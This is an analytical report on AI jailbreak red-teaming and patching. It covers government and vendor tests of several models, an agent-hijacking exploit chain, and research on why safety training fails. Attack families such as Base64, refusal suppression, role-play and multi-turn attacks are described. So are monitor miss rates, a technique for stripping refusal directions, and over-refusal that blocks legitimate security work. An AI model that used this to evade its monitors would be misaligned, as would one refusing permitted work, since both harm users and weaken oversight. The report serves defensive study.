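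Sixteen experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety also attacked ChatGPT Agent. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either patched each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it doesn't say how many it patched. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some but not all layers of defense. It concluded that ChatGPT Agent appeared more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

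FAR.AI also warned that the product relied heavily on one component, a monitor that watched the agent's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI had tested a reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Retesting old failures shows whether a repair has held. The monitor caught 84% of the content it should have caught, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable.

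OpenAI set up what it calls a rapid remediation protocol for jailbreaks found after release. Reports come from social media, a bug bounty and the product's traffic. A team checks that the jailbreak is reproducible and that the automated systems missed it. The team then patches those systems, updates the safety tests and decides whether the model needs retraining.

#### How much harder the attacks became

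According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the whole moderation system became substantially stronger during the work. Towards the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it triggered many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker who triggered that many flags would probably have lost their account before finishing the attack.

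OpenAI tested this last line of defense during the red-teaming by sending two days of the testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. Its staff reviewed and banned the accounts of everyone who had been active. That is encouraging, but the testers had no particular reason to hide. OpenAI lists using several accounts among the tactics it expects from real attackers, and spreading the work across many accounts would set off fewer flags on each.

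#### CAISI's attack was a different kind of problem

In July 2025 CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. In certain circumstances, they would have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI at first thought other security measures made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, redirect what it does. The combined attack worked about half the time.

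OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, much faster than most repairs described so far, but this is weak evidence of how quickly a developer can fix a jailbreak. In CAISI's attack, the user was the victim rather than the person seeking forbidden help, and the chain depended on software flaws that engineers could find and correct. Fixing those flaws would break the chain even if the model remained just as easy to hijack. OpenAI does not specify which parts of the chain it repaired.

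### Cybersecurity in 2026

UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 covered cyberattacks instead of biology. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). They developed it in six hours.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it had deployed prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The repair may have worked, but nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed it, and GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT and through the API.

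#### GPT-5.6

For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI describes several rounds in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to the launch, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it worse at public hacking benchmarks.

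By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. If UK AISI was right, the repairs stopped the reported attacks but not all the variants in the same families. The repairs could still have made the remaining variants harder to find, but the card doesn't give the times for individual rounds that would show this.

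OpenAI ran programs that searched for universal jailbreaks by several methods, using over 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. It judged each jailbreak by how many tasks the model completed in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of them under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so stopping the attack depended entirely on the safeguards. With blocking turned on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the problems at first and none after the repair described earlier.

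Despite this search, UK AISI's experts found other universal jailbreaks within hours. The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, because the experts could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Still, their success shows that a developer can't treat even a very large automated search as exhaustive.

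Four private red-teaming firms also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month with similar access. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards as their reports came in, and says it mitigated all their findings before launch.

#### What "ten times more" means

OpenAI writes that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. This doesn't mean that the model is ten times harder to jailbreak, because the figure doesn't separate attacks from ordinary security work. If a system used to block one request in a thousand and now blocks ten, the nine extra requests could be either. OpenAI accepts that the change will hinder some harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

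The safeguards seem to get in the way of legitimate specialists. OpenAI tested Sol on tasks meant to represent useful defensive work, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Sol completed 5% of the exploit-writing tasks under the standard safeguards and 90% under the looser safeguards for vetted defenders (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)).

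The monitoring system also missed some of OpenAI's hard test examples, catching 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber cases. The two sets may not be equally difficult, but the gap fits UK AISI's experience. Blocking a whole area of biology also disrupts less legitimate work than blocking the security tasks that many programmers do every day.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to check whether its earlier repairs had lasted, and found "no material regressions". The cyber jailbreaks that testers had reported produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development. OpenAI then tried systematic variations of the established attacks, and none produced a successful exploit.

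The old jailbreaks and the variants OpenAI tried still failed, but when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. It added mitigations for these and is still testing them. OpenAI had also trained Astra in new ways to resist jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show how much the individual patches helped keep the old jailbreaks from working.

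The card gives an estimate of 200,000 chip-hours for one measured part of this search. This is lower than the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6, but it doesn't show that OpenAI searched less. The new figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking programs, and OpenAI says its attackers have become more efficient.

Four private firms also attacked Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the task well. The result was better than for GPT-5.6, when the firms' reports led to repairs right up to the launch. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of those earlier findings would have met the same criteria, or how many lesser jailbreaks the firms found in Astra.

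#### Tests of the model alone

OpenAI also tested its models without the surrounding safeguards, using a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by attacking programs.

| Share of jailbreak prompts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

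GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September. OpenAI had told the attacking programs to write prompts that would beat its past models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly and the improvement over it looks huge. The older model's low scores don't show how often it would fail against attacks not designed to beat it.

OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacking program it had kept out of training, to check that Astra had not simply learned the attacks in its training data. It published only combined scores for the two halves. Even if all of Astra's cybersecurity failures came from the unfamiliar program, Astra would still have refused about 83% of that program's prompts. This is a good result for the model on its own, though a program that succeeds on one prompt in six would soon get through by trying repeatedly.

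Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt to its answers over several turns. In these tests, OpenAI counts a defense as successful only if it blocks every attempt the attacker is allowed.

OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores in the multi-turn tests may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Astra shows a smaller version of this effect in a test by SecureBio, an outside organisation. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also turned away 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from about 1%.

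### Is it taking longer to find a jailbreak?

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also found that experts needed about 40 times longer to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model than in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

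In a talk, Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at UK AISI, gives what appear to be the underlying times (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). These can be compared with the 2026 results.

| System that UK AISI attacked | Subject | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed models | Biological misuse | About 10 minutes |
| Later model, six months on | Biological misuse | About 7 hours |
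| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, several rounds | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |

The rise for biology is too large to be luck, but it comes from comparing only two models. It also doesn't extend to other subjects. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer that reports a large improvement may have made it only in the area it was most worried about.

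The table shows no clear rise for cybersecurity between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had considerably strengthened its safeguards. However, "within hours" is too vague to rule out a modest improvement or a decline.

Davies attributes the gains to developers' effort and investment, not to models becoming more intelligent. In UK AISI's data, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. The institute's report attributes differences between companies to "how much company effort and resource" goes into defenses (Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*). If that's right, jailbreaks are unlikely to disappear just because models improve, but continued spending on repairs should make models more resistant to them.

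#### Why the times are hard to compare

All of these times depend on what the testers were allowed to see. Anthropic gave government testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known vulnerabilities, live classifier scores and unprotected versions of its models. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each layer of defense in turn. OpenAI gave UK AISI similar help. Outsiders usually see only a refusal, and may lose their accounts after too many refusals. Most criminals would therefore need much longer than six hours to find the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, though nobody has measured how much longer.

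Privileged access probably varied from round toround, so it may have affected the trend. The testers also changed. Anthropic says that long collaborations let outside teams learn its systems in depth and find more complex vulnerabilities, and Davies stresses that attacks become more sophisticated as defenses improve. If a team that knows the system better still needs six hours, the safeguards may have become stronger.

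Automation could bring the time needed to find a jailbreak back down. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

The time it takes to find a jailbreak also matters less once someone has shared it. The first attacker may spend seven hours, but the next can copy the prompt in seconds. The harm then depends mostly on how soon the developer notices and how long the repair takes, so search time alone is not enough to estimate it.

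### Who gets to test again

The repeated rounds happened because the companies chose to allow them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get Anthropic's newest model before its 2026 release. Only selected American organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with the public Claude Fable 5.1. UK AISI can still look for jailbreaks in a public model after launch, but by then anyone else can exploit the weaknesses it finds.

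The original Fable 5 also has no public series of rounds like the one for GPT-5.6. Anthropic reported CAISI's favourable opinion of its safeguards after the Amazon report, but AISI's blog has no post about them. AISI's September 2026 post about Astra covers unauthorised attacks the model carried out in simulations, not jailbreaks.

Google is even harder to assess. UK AISI's post about strengthening developers' safeguards, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI later announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, in December 2025.

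## Which patches carry over to other families of jailbreak?

Patches that detect harmful content carry over best to new families of jailbreak, followed by patches that recognise a technique, such as role-play, and then by patches that detect the wording of one attack. A patch that recognises a technique usually stops new prompts that use it but does much less against other techniques. The evidence for this ordering is fairly consistent, but much of it comes from small open models, and researchers disagree about how much jailbreaks have in common with one another inside the model.

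Researchers classify jailbreaks in different ways, so what one paper calls a new family may be a variant in another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, divides single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and assigns each attack to its dominant mechanism.

### Why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues proposed two causes for the success of jailbreaks, and each calls for different patches.

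"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of jailbreaks **competing objectives**. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For example, the prompt can tell the model to begin its answer with enthusiastic agreement. Training rewards the model for following harmless-looking instructions like this one, and a refusal is very unlikely to follow such an opening. This attack got GPT-4 to answer 22% of 32 harmful requests, most of which it refused when asked plainly. When the researchers changed the opening to "Hello!", the rate fell to 6%. Another attack, which banned words common in refusals, worked on 25% of the requests, but on none when the researchers reversed its rules.

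The other cause is **mismatched generalization**, in which a model learns skills from its training text that its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests when they were encoded this way. GPT-3.5, a less capable model, answered only 3%, mainly because it couldn't understand the encoded text.

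A developer can narrow a gap in coverage by adding examples of the missing form to the safety training, as researchers did with past-tense requests. But this addresses one gap at a time, and a more capable model may have new ones. The developer can also use a separate classifier, provided that it can interpret whatever the main model can. Wei and colleagues call this requirement "safety-capability parity". For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

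More training examples won't remove the conflict between objectives, because it comes from what training rewards. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution may require teaching the model human values from the first stage of training. Blocklists address neither cause, but several other patches already described reduce the problem. A separate classifier doesn't have to trade safety against helpfulness. OpenAI's ranking of instructions teaches the model which instruction to follow when two conflict, and removing prefilling takes away one way to force the model to begin its reply by agreeing.

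This explanation is plausible but not settled. The researchers couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so they could confirm it only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were not sufficiently understood.

Attackers can exploit both causes at once. On Anthropic's Claude v1.3, asking the model to open its reply agreeably worked on none of the 32 requests, forbidding it to use words of refusal worked on 16%, and encoding the request in Base64 worked on 38%. Combining all three worked on 66%. A developer who tests a patch only against single techniques could therefore badly overestimate how well the patch works. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that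 techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination.

### What the patch detects

A patch that matches an exact string should stop only people who copy the reported prompt. The GPT-3.5 results from 2023 are consistent with this, since many public prompts that had stopped working worked again once reworded.

Short lists of text patterns carry over a little better. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. Developers build these safeguards from the same parts as jailbreak filters, though they aren't jailbreak filters themselves. A blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the actions it should have blocked.

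If a patch detects a **surface form**, such as nonsense characters or encoded text, it should stop every attack that looks that way, including ones nobody has seen, but the same request in ordinary prose should get past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found this pattern with a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The filter blocked all 100 harmful requests that carried a machine-made suffix but none of the 100 attacks that a search program had assembled from fluent sentences, a weakness that testing only on suffixes would have missed.

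Yang's results show how a set of text-matching rules can look better than it is after repeated patching. The main rule set had 174 patterns, and its developers had added a rule whenever a case in one test collection exposed a gap. The patched rules missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in that collection and 52.9% in an outside collection, which covered subjects the rules didn't target.

Surface-form patches are still worth having, because expert attackers rely heavily on disguise. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks collected from Anthropic's bug bounty, government testers and published papers, 19 of which used ciphers. The researchers chose the jailbreaks to cover a broad range of attacks, so this isn't an estimate of how common ciphers are in practice. It does suggest that patching one cipher would leave attackers with plenty of others.

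A patch aimed at a **technique** should stop new prompts built on the same trick, whatever their wording. For example, Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. The AIM prompt worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but none to Claude. Another role-play prompt worked on 53% for GPT-4 and none for Claude, and a third, which added a further trick, worked on 50% for GPT-4 and 9% for Claude. Claude also refused a harmless control question when the researchers put it inside a role-play prompt, so it seems to have learned to refuse the format itself. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the researchers' other attacks still worked on Claude.

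Later results look similar. The best rapid-response classifier generalized well within a family, cutting the success rate of modified versions of strategies it had seen by 93.6%. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and colleagues trained a detector on human-written jailbreaks and tested it on two kinds of machine-made attack that it had not seen in training. Among the attacks that drew a harmful answer, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

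A patch that detects **harmful content** should work however the user asks, because an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon still has to obtain them. It is likely to miss requests whose harmful purpose isn't visible in the text, and subjects it wasn't trained on. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a guard model (a language model trained to judge prompts and answers against a safety policy) blocked 98% of plain harmful requests, 98% of harmful requests with a suffix and 96% of the fluent attacks. Anthropic's classifiers, built from written rules, did similarly well against techniques left out of their training data.

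Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that the guard model was less effective against a different kind of attacker. When the search program looked for prompts that would get past the guard model, it succeeded 3% of the time. A language model that rewrote its own prompts succeeded 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth of the search effort. *DoubtProbe* (2026) points out that judging a prompt's meaning is a fragile defense when the attack makes that meaning hard to recover.

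Piet and colleagues tested another way to detect jailbreaks by their effects. When a model gives a harmful answer, their monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the question and tries it on ten other harmful questions. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor counts the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 51% of one kind of machine-made attack and 79% of another, compared with 10% and 14% for the trained detector. Because it has to run the model many times for each suspicious prompt, it is better suited to finding new attacks than to blocking them live. It also can't detect a jailbreak that works for only one question.

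Finally, a patch can detect a **pattern of behaviour**, such as an account that triggers dozens of refusals in an afternoon. This should catch people who need many attempts, whatever technique they use, but should miss those who copy a working jailbreak and use it once, or who spread their attempts over many accounts. The evidence is limited because the testers OpenAI banned in its ChatGPT Agent trial weren't trying to hide.

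Multi-turn attacks show why a developer might want to look beyond single messages. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compared three guardrails on six families of attack. All three let through at least 98.5% of the sessions in ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack. Most of those sessions didn't end in a successful jailbreak, but the best guardrail reduced the success rate only from 16.3% to 16.2%. A system that tracked how the conversation developed might do better, though *HE-Guardrail* didn't test that.

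| What the patch detects | Expected reach | Strongest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact string | Copies of the reported prompt | Rewording revived many prompts that had stopped working on GPT-3.5 | Someone has to keep adding strings |
| A surface form | Any attack with the same appearance | One filter stopped every prompt with a suffix and no fluent attacks | It blocks harmless text that looks similar |
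| A technique | New prompts in the same family | Claude v1.3 resisted most role-play but fell to other attacks | The model may refuse harmless uses of the format |
| Harmful content | Most families, within the subjects it covers | A guard model blocked 96–98% of three kinds of attack | More computation, and false positives near the forbidden subject |
| A user's behaviour | Any technique that takes many attempts | OpenAI's trial bans of its own testers | It acts late and can catch legitimate researchers |

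### Do different jailbreaks work the same way inside the model?

Two studies of open models reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether all jailbreaks disrupt a model in the same way. If they did, a developer could study one family and build a defense against the rest.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a common component. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and recorded the internal activations of four models on each request with and without the jailbreak. For each type j that worked well enough, they averaged the difference over the set of requests D:

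$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(a_{\text{jailbreak}}(x) - a_{\text{plain}}(x)\big)$$

The result, v_j, is a direction in the model's activation space that represents what the jailbreak changes. The researchers then reran prompts that had jailbroken the model, and subtracted the direction for one type of jailbreak from the activations while the model answered.

All the attacks had worked before the subtraction, so the success rate started at 100%. Subtracting a jailbreak's direction lowered the average to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the direction. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 57% to 71%, so disruption alone explains only part of the effect. A direction taken from nonsense suffixes also worked against role-play, and one taken from role-play worked against nonsense suffixes. Adding a jailbreak's direction to plain harmful requests made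 the models answer many that they would otherwise have refused, which suggests that the direction captures something that makes jailbreaks work.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether probes could predict from a model's activations that a jailbreak would succeed. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on five open models. On attack methods they had seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

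Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, trained each probe on nine and tested it on the tenth. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. A probe does worse than guessing when a cue it learned predicts the opposite result for the new attack. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features, though they accept that there might be a universal feature their probes couldn't find. The probes did transfer fairly well on one model, a Mistral model without explicit safety training, so transfer may depend on how the developer trained the model.

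These results conflict less than they appear to, because Ball and colleagues changed the models' behaviour, while Kirch and colleagues only predicted it. Pushing a model back towards refusal could stop many kinds of jailbreak even if the prompts share no recognisable feature. Earlier research had found that a single internal direction controls refusal in such models. If subtracting a jailbreak's direction mostly moves the model along this refusal direction, it would stop jailbreaks from every family but might also make the model refuse harmless requests. The main test used only successful jailbreaks, so it didn't measure how many more harmless requests the model would refuse.

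Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and another cipher, along with multi-turn attacks, and noted that other kinds of attack might work quite differently. Their finding is therefore weakest for the ciphers that expert attackers often use.

Ball and colleagues also found that most effective jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, so a probe trained to read this signal might miss them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe failed this way on one open model, where it flagged 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the fluent attacks. On a second model, with stronger safety training, it flagged 49% of the fluent attacks. Their probes were simple and trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, so the result doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's more elaborate probes. It does show that a developer should test a probe on actual attacks, and test it again for each new model.

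#### Recent defenses that seem to transfer

Several papers from 2026 report better transfer. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. When the researchers trained it only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and machine-made suffixes to the training data raised the average only to 96.6%.

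Encouragingly, the defense in *AttentionSwitch* seems to have learned about harmful requests in general instead of the tricks that disguise them. But it also refused about 10% of the harmless prompts in a test for excessive refusal. In the WildTeaming experiment, training on plain harmful requests caused very few wrongful refusals but left most disguised attacks working. Because the methods and tests differ, it's unclear how much of the *AttentionSwitch* defense's success against other jailbreaks comes from a better method and how much from refusing more readily.

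*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) also trains without real jailbreaks. It simulates the internal states that a jailbreak might produce and trains the system to correct them. It reports consistent gains against six families of jailbreak, including machine-made suffixes and long role-play templates. As with *AttentionSwitch*, the researchers who built the defense also tested it.

Some papers report that a defense carries over to other subjects, rather than to other jailbreak techniques. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studied models that read both images and text. A defense built from jailbreaks about one kind of harm, such as violence, worked about as well on four other kinds as a defense built from the study's main data. This would help a developer whose bug reports all concern one subject, but it doesn't show that the defense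 would stop a different technique.

In *HE-Guardrail*, how well a guardrail worked depended on the family of jailbreak. Llama Guard let through 3% of prompts with machine-made suffixes, while another guardrail, GradSafe, let through 77%. On AutoDAN, a program that writes more fluent attacks, Llama Guard let through 21% and GradSafe only 4%. A single average over several families would hide which ones a developer still had to worry about.

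### Keeping a detector current

A detector can also lose accuracy as attackers gradually change their prompts, even if no completely new family of jailbreak appears. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a collection of prompts from 2023, then ran it unchanged on prompts from later months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

Regular retraining solved most of this problem. A detector retrained every week caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while a fixed detector caught 95.8%. Both blocked 0.1% of harmless prompts. The researchers trained each new version on the labels the previous version had given that week's prompts. This worked as well as training on the correct labels, so nobody had to label the new prompts by hand.

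Self-labelling depends on attacks changing slowly. If a new technique appears, the detector will probably label it harmless, and retraining will reinforce the mistake. The method also needs enough human-labelled data at the start. When people had labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while a detector retrained with correct labels caught 99.8%.

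The monitor that tests prompts on other questions is slow, but it recognises new families of jailbreak that the faster, retrained detector doesn't. It could detect 75% of the harmful jailbreaks that the detector missed. An analyst could check the ones it finds and add them to the detector's training data.

The collection probably makes retraining look easier than it is. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates on one website. The researchers sampled these templates according to users' votes and combined them with different harmful questions, so a popular template would recur many times after it first appeared. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Their results are good evidence about public jailbreaks that people copy, but weak evidence about an expert trying to get past a particular company's classifier.

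### What does a second safeguard add?

If no single patch stops every family, a developer can combine several. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they both miss the same attacks.

Most pairs fall between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂ that judge the same prompt:

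$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. When both miss rates are 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × ρ, so 5.5% of attacks would get through at a correlation of 0.5.

Yang measured how real safeguards combine, using 560 agent actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions alone and 5.2% together. If their errors were independent, they would have missed only 1.1% together, so the results imply a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing a judge with the 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% alone, but the pair missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors.

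Simple rules can add more protection than another AI judge, even though they are easier to evade. When Yang counted every action that a safeguard failed to stop outright, adding the rules to panels of three judges caught 86 more cases across four panels, while adding a fourth judge caught 22 more. Even the blocklist, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions when used alone, caught nine.

A patch can also improve a safeguard's own score without making the whole system safer. When Yang added rules about cloud computing, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that the panels of judges had missed. The same may be true when a developer reports a better score for one repaired classifier, so the figure that matters is the attack success rate against the whole system.

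Yang's actions came from fixed collections, and nobody wrote them to exploit the safeguards' shared weaknesses. On another collection from a third party, where every safeguard missed most cases, the misses of paired rules and judges were still only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Real attackers make things worse by searching for the few prompts that get past every safeguard. Once someone finds and shares such a prompt, it may work nearly every time, even if the average miss rate is 1%.

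Tests of a combined system support this caution. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around a model and attacked the combined system. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks succeeded than the safeguards' separate results had predicted. The system also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. No developer could sell a product that refuses so often, but the same problem occurs on a smaller scale whenever a developer adds a filter after each report and never removes one.

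*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports more practical combinations of defenses at different stages of the system. On two recent small models from OpenAI and Google, they cut the success of five kinds of attack by 85% to 100%. The most effective combinations refused 7% to 8% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. A milder option refused only 1.2% but lowered the models' scores on a test of general helpfulness by 6% and 10%.

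### Is a fast repair worth making?

The main argument against fast repairs is that they leave in place both causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues identified. The model can still produce the forbidden content, and the next attacker only has to ask in a different way. Nasr and colleagues raised the same objection by distinguishing between blocking an exploit and fixing a vulnerability. Slower repairs don't necessarily do better. Training against many-shot attacks mostly made attackers write longer prompts, and GPT-4o resisted old suffixes but could still be jailbroken with past-tense requests. Published defenses that seemed robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimised their prompts against them.

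However, most people who use a jailbreak probably didn't invent it. If thousands of users copy the same few templates, quickly blocking those templates prevents a lot of misuse, even though an expert can write a new one. The results on retraining suggest that public jailbreaks change slowly enough for a developer to keep up. A fast patch also gives the developer time to make a broader one, for example by blocking a reported string the same day and then retraining a classifier on the harmful content it elicits.

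Patching jailbreaks quickly does much less against someone seeking help with a biological weapon, who may have the skill and patience to look for a new technique and won't publish it. Against that kind of attacker, a developer needs safeguards that already cover families of jailbreak it hasn't seen, and the number of jailbreaks it has patched is weak evidence of whether it has them.

Developers may still need to patch jailbreaks as models get smarter. Davies reports that in a competition UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models, those with higher scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, tended to resist attacks slightly better. The differences were small compared with the 40-fold increase in the time needed to break biology safeguards, which he credits to targeted investment. The latest models from different companies also varied widely. His team broke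 some in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours.

This partly supports Wei and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that scale alone would not make models safe. They also warned that scale could make models less safe by giving them abilities that safety training doesn't cover, but the competition results show no sign of that overall. The investment Davies describes went into separate classifiers and extra training for robustness, both of which can protect against much more than a single reported prompt. His finding is therefore a reason for developers to keep spending on safeguards, but it isn't evidence that patching jailbreaks one at a time would achieve the same result.
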